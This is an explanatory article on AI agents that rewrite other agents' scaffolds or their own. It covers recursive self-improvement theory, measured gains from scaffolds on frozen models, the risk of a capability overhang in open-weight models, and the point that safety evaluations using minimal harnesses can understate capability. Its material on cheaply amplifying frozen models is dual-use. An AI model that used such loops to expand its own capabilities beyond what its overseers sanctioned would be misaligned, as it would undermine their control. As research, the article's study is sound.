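# AI agents that improve other agents, and the capability overhang from better scaffolds

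## Agents, scaffolds and self-improvement

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can start programs, edit files or search the web to reach a goal. Engineers call this software a scaffold or, in much of the writing from 2026, a harness. A scaffold is mostly ordinary text and code, which language models now write well, so an agent can rewrite another agent's scaffold or its own. The rewritten agent may then do better at its tasks even if nobody retrains its model. Research on self-improving agents studies what happens when people repeat this rewriting.

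The engineering is very new. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, notes from an industry retreat on software development, recalls that nobody at the previous retreat, early in 2026, had heard of "harness engineering"; by July the subject had a whole session. The research literature grew about as suddenly. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers on AI systems that help improve themselves, 74 per cent of them from 2026, though the search favoured recent work, which probably exaggerates the surge.

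### One agent, one task

A language model takes in text and returns a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set in training. It retains nothing between calls, so the text the software sends it must include any information it needs about a half-finished job.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a monthly report that crashes on 29 February. The scaffold sends the model a prompt made up of standing instructions (work in small steps, run the tests before finishing), a description of each available tool and the format for using it, a file of notes from earlier sessions, and finally the programmer's request.

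The model returns text that includes a line in the agreed format meaning "run the test suite". This line is a tool call. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold finds the line, checks that the command is permitted, runs it and captures the output, which might be two hundred lines with one failure in a file that handles dates. The scaffold adds this output to the prompt and calls the model again. The second reply contains a call to read the date file, the third a call to edit it, and the fourth a call to rerun the tests, which now pass. The fifth reply is a short summary with no tool call, which the scaffold's stopping rule treats as the end. Before closing, the scaffold may have the model add a line to the notes file about where the date code is. The next session's prompt will include that line, which is the agent's only memory in this example. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*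 (Weng, 2026) lists using files as persistent memory among the standard design patterns.

At every step in this story, whoever wrote the scaffold had to choose how it would behave. They had to decide which part of the test output to give the model if it ran to 200,000 lines, and whether to retry a malformed tool call and with what error message. Giving the model more text is often worse, because models attend to only part of a long prompt. Fowler mentions a developer who keeps the file of standing instructions under 200 lines for this reason. Choices like these change how often the agent finishes the job, even when the model stays the same.

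Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put the division into symbols. An agent at time $t$ is a pair

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts $p_t$, memory $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$ (the stopping rule, the retries, the permission check). A model is frozen when $\theta$ stays the same while someone alters $\Sigma$.

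To speak of improvement, we also need an evaluator, which is anything that turns a piece of work into a score, such as the test suite in the example, a proof checker, a human rater, or a second language model that grades the first. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and use "judge" for learned or prompted ones without it. "Better" means better according to some evaluator, so if the tests don't cover 29 February, an agent that leaves the bug in place scores as well as one that fixes it.

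### Changing the scaffold and changing the weights

Changing a model's weights requires the weights, training data or reward signals, and enough specialised processors for a model of that size. For a closed model, only the developer and customers who use a fine-tuning service on the developer's terms can do this. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware and skill can change its weights.

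A person needs a text editor and a paid account with the model's provider to change a scaffold. The edit may take minutes, and restoring the old file undoes it. Most of the expense comes from testing whether the edit helped. Trying fifty candidate scaffolds on a hundred tasks each takes five thousand runs of the agent, and the provider charges for every run. The bill can be large for a hobbyist, but the work doesn't require a data centre or access to the model's weights.

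Ren and colleagues draw the same contrast without giving figures. They describe training as slower and more expensive, but say it produces a stable change that shows across many tasks, while scaffold changes are faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context. The person who made a scaffold change can easily undo it, but reversing it is much harder once many other people have copied the file.

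An agent can also change its own scaffold. A scaffold is a folder of files, and coding agents are designed to open files, edit them and run the result. A typical agent can't change its model's weights, because it only has access to the model over a network.

Scaffold edits seem to improve agents only in limited ways. *SIA*, a 2026 paper on systems that alter both an agent's model and its scaffold, reviews earlier scaffold-rewriting work and reports a recurring finding that the edits concentrate on software hygiene (parsing, retries, the routing of tool calls) and rarely add new reasoning about the subject matter. An agent that stops losing its own test output will fix more bugs, but its model is no better at reasoning about them.

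### Recursive self-improvement before language models

The theory is some sixty years older than the practice. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the intelligence of a gifted human, whose makers would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. His better-known version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which History of Information dates to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth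 century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper.

The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement.

EURISKO, an early program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could alter and test. It worked up to a point, but Ren and colleagues relay a criticism from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the field, that the program depended on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules by hand. Lenat therefore did much of the evaluation himself. In 1987, Schmidhuber proposed using an evolutionary process to evolve the learning procedure as well as the solutions it found.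 In the 1990s, he and others added the success-story algorithm, a rule that makes a learner undo earlier changes to itself if it has not gained reward faster since making them.

The purest design came in 2003. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, on the condition that it first proves the rewrite worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function such as the expected sum of future rewards,

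$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right],$$

where $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ the end of its life and $\mu$ a distribution over what the environment may do. The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a pair it makes the switch, and the new code may contain a new proof searcher. "Leaving the code alone" includes the option of searching on for something better, so a rewrite that passes the test is the best available relative to the axioms, the resources and the initial search strategy. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality.

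The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. It can never prove some of them, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Many more have no proof that the machine could find with its limited time and memory. In practice, this second restriction is probably the crippling one. Nobody can write down axioms that imply a clearer error message will help a coding agent fix more bugs.

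Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, discussed the dynamics of self-improvement in a December 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that humans have improved their knowledge and methods for millennia with brains that stayed roughly the same, whereas an AI could also improve the algorithms it runs on. Writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories would look like any other programming job, but the AI could then install the new algorithm in itself and become better at further work. He compared this to a bond that pays ten dollars of interest a year. The owner's total grows linearly if the interest is spent, but compounds if it is used to buy more bonds.

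From this he predicted that a self-improving system should either stall almost at once or race ahead within weeks or hours, with only a narrow "keyhole" for anything in between. One of his examples of stalling was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can process its own code, but it gets only a single boost from doing so. Another was EURISKO, which modified some of its own rules. Those rules made a few more changes, and then the system stopped improving.

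The forecast is weaker than the distinction it rests on. Readers of the post objected at the time that returns to research within one domain tend to shrink, and a simple equation supports them. Let capability $y$ grow as $dy/dt = k y^a$. Growth is exponential at $a = 1$ and blows up in finite time above 1, but every value between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes ($a = 1/2$ gives a quadratic curve). In this model, growth between those extremes doesn't require finely tuned returns. Yudkowsky wrote that equations of this sort can't really describe a self-improving AI, and his later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on reinvested cognition as the key issue and an open problem.

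### Testing in place of proof

Before language models, self-modifying systems had to search through low-level instructions or raw network weights, where nearly every random change is useless. A language model can read a scaffold written in Python, along with a record of the agent's failures, and propose an edit that a competent programmer might have tried, which makes the search much smaller.

The other change is the standard of acceptance. Instead of requiring a proof, today's loops run the old and new versions on a set of tasks and keep whichever scores higher. This is closer to the success-story algorithm than to the Gödel machine. This test accepts useful changes that no one could prove useful, but it also accepts some that aren't useful. Suppose the old scaffold solves 40 out of 100 tasks and the new one solves 46. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference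 is about 7 tasks, so a gain of 6 could easily be luck. A loop that keeps every such gain will accumulate a fair number of changes that scored higher by chance, as well as tricks that work only on those 100 tasks.

So self-improving systems now rely mostly on an evaluator, where earlier designs relied on proof. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, the weakest, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. They also distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it may also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their collection study the bounded kind.

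### Who improves whom

"Self-improving agent" covers arrangements that have quite different prospects. It helps to write $I$ for the improving procedure, meaning everything that turns a record of test results into a proposed change and decides whether to keep it. One round of any loop is then

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = I(\Sigma_t, \text{results}_t).$$

*One agent improves another.* An improving agent reads the transcripts of a hundred bug-fixing sessions by a target agent, finds that many failures began when the scaffold cut off the end of the test output, and rewrites that part of the scaffold. The evaluator then reruns the tasks. The target agent may improve a lot, but these gains don't make the improving agent any better at its job, because nothing in the loop changes it.

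*An agent improves itself.* Now $\Sigma$ is the scaffold of the same agent that writes the edits. If the agent receives the full test output, it will fix more bugs, and since editing a scaffold is also programming, it may write better edits next time. This has to be tested, because skill at repairing date functions need not carry over to redesigning agents. The researcher also still sets the rest of the procedure: how many candidates to try, which ancestor to start from, and what counts as a pass. A researcher can easily move from the previous arrangement to this one by installing an improved target agent as the next improving agent.

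*An agent improves its own procedure for improving.* Here $I$ sits among the editable files, and a round reads

$$(\Sigma_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(\Sigma_t, I_t, \text{results}_t).$$

The agent might start to log which kinds of edit have failed, or change how it chooses what to try next. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this getting "better at getting better". *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, studies a modest version by testing whether the component that rewrites an agent's prompts can itself learn from one episode to the next.

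Writers disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term very broadly, even where humans do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off. In a narrower sense, which is more useful for telling the arrangements apart, a process is recursive when an improvement to the system makes it better at producing further improvements. An agent that edits its own improvement procedure aims at this directly. An agent that edits only its task scaffold may achieve this as a side effect, and an agent that improves a separate target without changing itself does not achieve it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise insist that repeated optimization alone does not make a process recursive. On the evidence up to September 2026, the survey finds that some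 systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that none reliably accelerates.

Three questions remain open, and answering one may well leave the others unsettled. First, agents with better scaffolds may be better at AI research, so do these loops speed up AI progress as a whole, or do they stop producing improvements, as EURISKO did? Second, a new scaffold works on models already in use, including open-weight models that nobody can recall, so could potential gains build up unnoticed (a capability overhang) until one inexpensive discovery releases them all at once? Third, if someone makes such a discovery, perhaps with only a laptop and an account with a model provider, should they publish it, disclose it privately to the developers of the models it works on, or keep it secret?

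## How much a scaffold adds to a fixed model

All three questions depend on the size of the gain. If a better scaffold usually adds only a point or two to a model's success rate, a loop that finds better scaffolds won't change much, and nobody has much reason to keep a scaffold secret. Published measurements range from no detectable effect to gains of 37 points or more on a single benchmark, and they come from different kinds of tests.

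### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten more points on school arithmetic problems may take little effort, while ten more on unsolved research problems would be remarkable. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed expressing every gain as an equivalent increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

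Let $C$ be the training compute of a model that scores $p$ on some benchmark, and suppose that an enhancement such as a new scaffold raises its score to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks, and each doubling of training compute would add 5 points. A new scaffold raises the same model's score to 55 per cent. Three doublings would have had the same effect, so the scaffold is equivalent to using $2^3 = 8$ times the training compute. More generally, if a doubling adds $s$ points and the scaffold adds $\Delta$ points, the scaffold is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $2^{\Delta/s}$.

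Because $s$ is in the exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. The same 15 points equal a 32-fold increase in training compute if each doubling adds 3 points, but a 32,768-fold increase if each doubling adds 1 point. The larger figure mostly means that further training barely helps on that benchmark. For agents, $C'$ may not exist, since no amount of training gives a bare model tools. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many agent scaffolds and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead.

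### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They used "scaffolding" narrowly, for programs that organise a model's reasoning across several calls, and counted prompts and tools separately. One example of each type gives an idea of the gains and costs:

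| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as share of original training | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual and mathematical questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
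| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | over 10 on short programming exercises | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | over 22 on a coding benchmark | about 0.04% | unchanged |

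The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. Each one uses a case where a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it, and takes the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, GPT-3.5 with LATS solved more of the programming exercises than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is given as "over 10".

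"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reports that most of the enhancements it surveyed gave gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Developing an enhancement typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training run. That figure excludes the researchers' labour, and several methods use most of their compute later, each time they are run.

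Converting a method's gain into an equivalent increase in training compute is least reliable when the estimate rests on a single benchmark. Extra training compute tends to raise scores on nearly everything, but Toolformer's gain was worth 20 times the training compute on some tests, while it gained nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to one combination of data cleaning and majority voting and estimated a gain of 1,200,000 times on one mathematics benchmark and 6 times on another. They called some of these estimates implausibly high. The researchers who invent a method also choose which benchmarks to report. Repeating the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models gave much smaller gains, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several enhancements would yield far less than the product of their separate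 gains.

These figures describe models that are now several generations old, but they support the modest claim that in 2023 a cheap change to how people used a model could improve performance on a particular task as much as a considerably larger training run.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize published a comparison of one frontier model with two scaffolds. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

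The two differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows long, it uses compaction, which replaces old material with a summary.

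Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the post, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also began to drop the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces).

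ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

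The well-known pair of numbers compares maximum effort with high effort, so its 37-point gap doesn't appear in the table. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a run, compared with $26,000 to $50,000. The effort setting hardly matters under the Provider Adapter, perhaps because a model that still has its earlier conclusions doesn't need to derive them again. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run without averaging, so the odd dip at low effort may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the scaffolds at every level.

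The same model can play at a middling or nearly perfect level, depending on whether the software lets it retain its own reasoning. A safety test that used only the Standard harness would have missed much of what Astra can do.

The Provider Adapter's 37-point gain shouldn't be counted as new ability. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in its own products, so the Standard harness could equally be said to take the points away. OpenAI has an interest in that description. ARC Prize answers that a shared, minimal interface allows fair comparison between companies, and that a future general intelligence ought to cope with it.

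The model also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent under the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same harness, according to TNW's correction of its earlier coverage, so changing the model added about 55 points. Many reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. With both memory settings switched on, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, which ARC Prize describes as harder than those it used for the official scores.

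Public data is not enough to convert Astra's gap into a compute-equivalent gain, because that would require Standard-harness scores for a series of similar models trained with increasing amounts of compute. The score of 99.9 per cent is also so close to the ceiling that it sets only a loose lower limit on how much the better memory helped.

### Elaborate scaffolds on strong models

Restoring a model's memory is a basic fix, and many published scaffolds add much more, such as search trees, teams of specialised agents and separate memory systems. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested how much these components help when the model, hardware and time stay the same, in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*.

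The researchers' main benchmark was a set of about 30 past machine learning competitions. An agent receives a dataset, writes and trains a prediction model on one graphics processor, and submits predictions, which the researchers rank against the human entries. In most tests the agent had 24 hours. The researchers used open-weight language models, which they could run themselves. They mainly used GLM 5.2, with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and the smaller Gemma 4 31B for comparison.

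The study added one part of the scaffold at a time. In the simplest setup, the model could only write text. It received the task and a summary of the data, returned a complete program, and got the error message back if the program crashed. The next setup gave it a coding environment, where it could look through the data, edit files and run code as it worked. Adding this environment had the largest effect in the study, and even Gemma benefited.

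The researchers then had an outer program direct the search over solutions. One version always continued from the latest attempt, another continued from the best so far, a third balanced promising attempts against neglected ones, and a fourth made independent attempts and kept the best. No version did significantly better than any other. The widest gap in average ranking was 2.7 percentile points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6).

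Malena, an agent without the outer program, ran as a single session for the whole 24 hours, with a short reminder to continue whenever the model stopped. It won medals in 6.6 to 11.9 per cent more of the competitions than the four directed searches.

Extra agents didn't help either. On 14 of the harder competitions, Malena alone earned a medal 55.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers encouraged it to delegate work to subagents, the rate was 45.2 per cent. Three copies working in parallel reached 52.4 per cent, but three copies that could message each other reached only 33.3 per cent. The copies that could message each other had produced medal-winning entries in 53 per cent of cases, so most of their shortfall against Malena alone came from submitting the wrong entries.

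Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published systems built for similar work. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5 per cent of the competitions, and the best of the four won them in 47.1 per cent. On a second benchmark, where agents try to match results from recent scientific papers, Malena was slightly ahead of the best rival with GLM 5.2 and about level with it with Kimi K3. The exception was Gemma, the weakest model in this comparison. With Gemma, one of the elaborate systems had a higher average than Malena, though the intervals for the medal rate overlapped.

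Their explanation is that training now does what the scaffold used to do. Developers train recent models in coding environments, where the models plan, run code and correct errors over a long session. Records of the runs fit this account. Malena kept trying comparatively rare techniques, focused more on improving performance towards the end, and reused its own code throughout, without a program directing these steps.

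The researchers tuned Malena themselves and may have tuned the rival systems less well, although they fixed bugs in those systems and tried several configurations of them. Some of their intervals are wide. The competitions are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of the solutions. The evidence that Malena is no worse than the elaborate systems is stronger than the evidence for any exact margin. Malena also has a scaffold, which includes a shell, files, a careful prompt and tools for running jobs in the background.

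### Coding agents and time horizons

The best-known scaffolds are commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which their makers have refined for particular models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether these agents beat a simple research scaffold. It compared them on METR's estimate of how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls to half.

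METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. ReAct is a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, several copies of the model suggest actions and others rate them before the agent takes one. METR resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, so Triframe looked somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

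METR gave the Claude Code runs four times as many tokens, and the estimate barely changed. Claude Code and Codex may still have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Both models tested are also well behind the current ones.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports runs of three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, with each model tested under three scaffolds. One scaffold had only a command line, with a limit of 30 seconds per command, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of task accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in success, the choice of model for 2.7 per cent and the scaffold for 0.3 per cent. The small shares for model and scaffold still allow a typical spread in success rate of up to about 8 percentage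 points between models and 3 between scaffolds, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25. One model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse under one scaffold than under the others.

Scaffolds made more difference to token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. GLM-5.3's token use per solved task was about the same under all three scaffolds.

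Updates to the coding agent Qwen Code also seem to have added little. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases with one fixed model and, according to Brilliantov and colleagues, found no statistically significant improvement. The study used 50 tasks and ran each twice, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases where one model's score changed a lot with its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. On the related SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. One leaderboard reported a swing of nearly 48 points for a single model.

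Opus 4.5 gained more than nine points with Claude Code in the first comparison but showed no measurable gain in METR's. The baselines differed, and the standardised scaffold used in the first may have suited Opus worse than the ReAct scaffold METR used. The first comparison also tested fixing faults in existing software, which is close to what people use Claude Code for, while METR's tasks are more varied.

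Some reported differences between scaffolds are probably noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 27 points, or 4 tasks out of 15. Rerunning one of the other configurations unchanged moved its score by 2 tasks. One scaffold came last for all three models, which is a little more convincing than the size of any gap.

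### When gains are large and when training absorbs them

The large gains in these tests mostly came from giving the model something it lacked. Brilliantov and colleagues saw their biggest effect when they gave a model that could only write programs the means to run them. Astra improved when it could keep its reasoning. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes general scaffolding, such as a shell, a file system and ordinary context management, from scaffolding designed for one kind of environment. It hypothesises that stronger models increasingly build the specialised part for themselves. ARC Prize saw Astra do something like this in a further test where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols.

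Chain of thought is probably the clearest case of a scaffolding technique being absorbed into the model. In the 2023 estimates, it was a prompting technique worth a factor of more than 9 on many benchmarks. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so prompting them to reason step by step can't add much.

Absorption also makes a model more dependent on the setting it trained in. A model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning performs worse when a scaffold deletes that reasoning. The same dependence may help explain a result in *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents had to improve small language models by further training. Models scored higher with their own developers' scaffolds than with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The one exception was Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1 per cent with Claude Code and 17.3 per cent with OpenCode. Many of these scores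 come from single runs, so they are suggestive at best.

Weaker models often have more to gain, but only from certain kinds of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified as an agent that chose its own steps, and 38.8 per cent in a fixed pipeline that found the fault, wrote a repair and checked it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 per cent with a minimal scaffold and 63.7 per cent with its vendor's. The much newer Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82 per cent with the minimal one, which is strong evidence that the models themselves have improved. The figures include no run of Opus 4.7 with an elaborate scaffold, so they don't prove that one would add nothing.

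A fixed pipeline makes decisions that a weak model would get wrong, whereas advice helps only if the model can follow it. In *HarnessX* (2026), an automated loop proposed changes to prompts and settings, which raised SWE-bench scores only for models strong enough to act on them. Davidson and colleagues had likewise noticed that chain of thought helped larger models more.

A scaffold can also add more on long tasks, if they involve a lot of text and not just many hours. Malena's sessions lasted a day, but much of that time went on training prediction models, and Brilliantov and colleagues note that context windows of a million tokens are now affordable. Long games in ARC-AGI-3 overflowed the Standard harness's much smaller context limit, and how the software handled the overflow mattered a lot.

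Training can build the gain from a scaffold only into the next model. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded stays the same, so a scaffold that supplies what the model lacks can still raise its scores years later.

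## How one agent improves another

People designed most of the scaffolds compared so far. They read transcripts of failed runs, guessed at the cause, changed a prompt or a few lines of code, and ran the tasks again. Coding agents can do all of this, and since 2023 researchers have built loops in which one agent does it for another.

### The search loop

Most of these loops follow roughly the same outline:

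```
archive = starting scaffolds, their scores and their transcripts
repeat N times:
    the improving agent reads the archive
    the improving agent writes one or more new scaffolds
    for each new scaffold that loads without an error:
        run the target agent with it on the search tasks
        score the runs
        save the scaffold, scores and transcripts in the archive
pick the best scaffold in the archive
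test it on held-out tasks
```

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate". The loop compares candidate agents on a set of search tasks. The final test needs different tasks, because the winner may have scored best on the search tasks by luck.

The target agent, which consists of a frozen model and a scaffold, attempts each search task, producing a transcript and a score. These runs account for most of the cost of a search. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared 40 scaffolds in one search for answering questions whose facts lie in separate documents. Trying every scaffold on all 300 search questions would take 12,000 attempts, each with up to four calls to the target's model.

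The improving agent has to work out from the transcripts why runs failed, and it is hard to tell a faulty scaffold from a model that can't do the task. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests comparing what the model was trying to do with what happened. If the model worked out the right repair but the editing tool rejected its format, or the shell lost track of the working folder, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool worked, the model had the information it needed, and repeated attempts still failed on the substance of the task, the improving agent should leave the scaffold alone. One failed run rarely settles the question, since the model may have mistyped something. An agent that adds a rule to the prompt after every such mistake soon has a long prompt full of contradictions.

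The improving agent then writes an edited scaffold, changing anything from a sentence in a prompt to several hundred lines of code. Writing the edit takes part of one coding-agent session, regardless of the number of search tasks. Loading the new file and trying it on a few examples takes seconds and catches most candidates that don't run. The rest run on the search tasks, and testing each one takes as much compute as testing the original scaffold did, or more if it makes more model calls.

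Loops differ in how they use the scores. Self-Harness, one of the systems reviewed by Shah and Kathrotia, accepts an edit only if it improves results on one set of tasks without worsening them on another. Other loops save every candidate and choose the best one at the end. Saving the failures is useful because the improving agent can read them before its next attempt.

### What the improving agent can read

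Three designs show how the method developed. *Self-Taught Optimizer* (STOP; Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to improve a program that improves other programs. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used GPT-4 to write new agents from scratch. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave a modern coding agent the complete records of earlier attempts.

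| Work | Improving model | Target's model | What the improving agent reads | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | its own code and a description of how tests score it | the improving program |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | code and scores of earlier agents | one function that sets how the agent answers |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code | several, depending on the task | code, scores and transcripts of all earlier candidates | the task scaffold's whole program |

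STOP begins with a short program, the seed improver. Its inputs are another program and a function that scores it. It asks the model for several better versions and returns whichever scores highest. The researchers then gave the improver its own code as the program to improve, so STOP is also an early example of an agent that rewrites itself. They judged each version of the improver by the programs it went on to produce:

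$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L)),$$

where $I$ is the improver, $L$ the language model and $D$ a set of tasks, each with a starting solution $s$ and a scoring function $u$. This is expensive, because every test of an improver means running it on all the tasks.

In the main experiment, the improver had to produce programs that find a hidden rule in noisy data. With GPT-4, average results on fresh problems rose over the first few rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers on five new kinds of problem. On random logic formulae, its programs scored 75.1 per cent, while those from the seed improver scored 21.2 per cent. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent. With GPT-3.5, average results got worse, and only 3 of 25 runs improved results by at least 3 per cent. The researchers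 didn't believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

Hu and colleagues used one agent to improve other, separate agents. They started with an archive of five human designs, including chain of thought and a debate between language models. In each round, GPT-4 described a new idea, wrote it as a Python function, checked twice that it was new, and repaired it up to five times if it crashed. On a set of small grid puzzles, the search ran for 25 rounds and tested each candidate five times on 20 puzzles, about 2,500 attempts in all. The best agents beat all five human designs on 60 held-out puzzles. On other benchmarks, the agents found by the search beat the human designs by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in mathematics.

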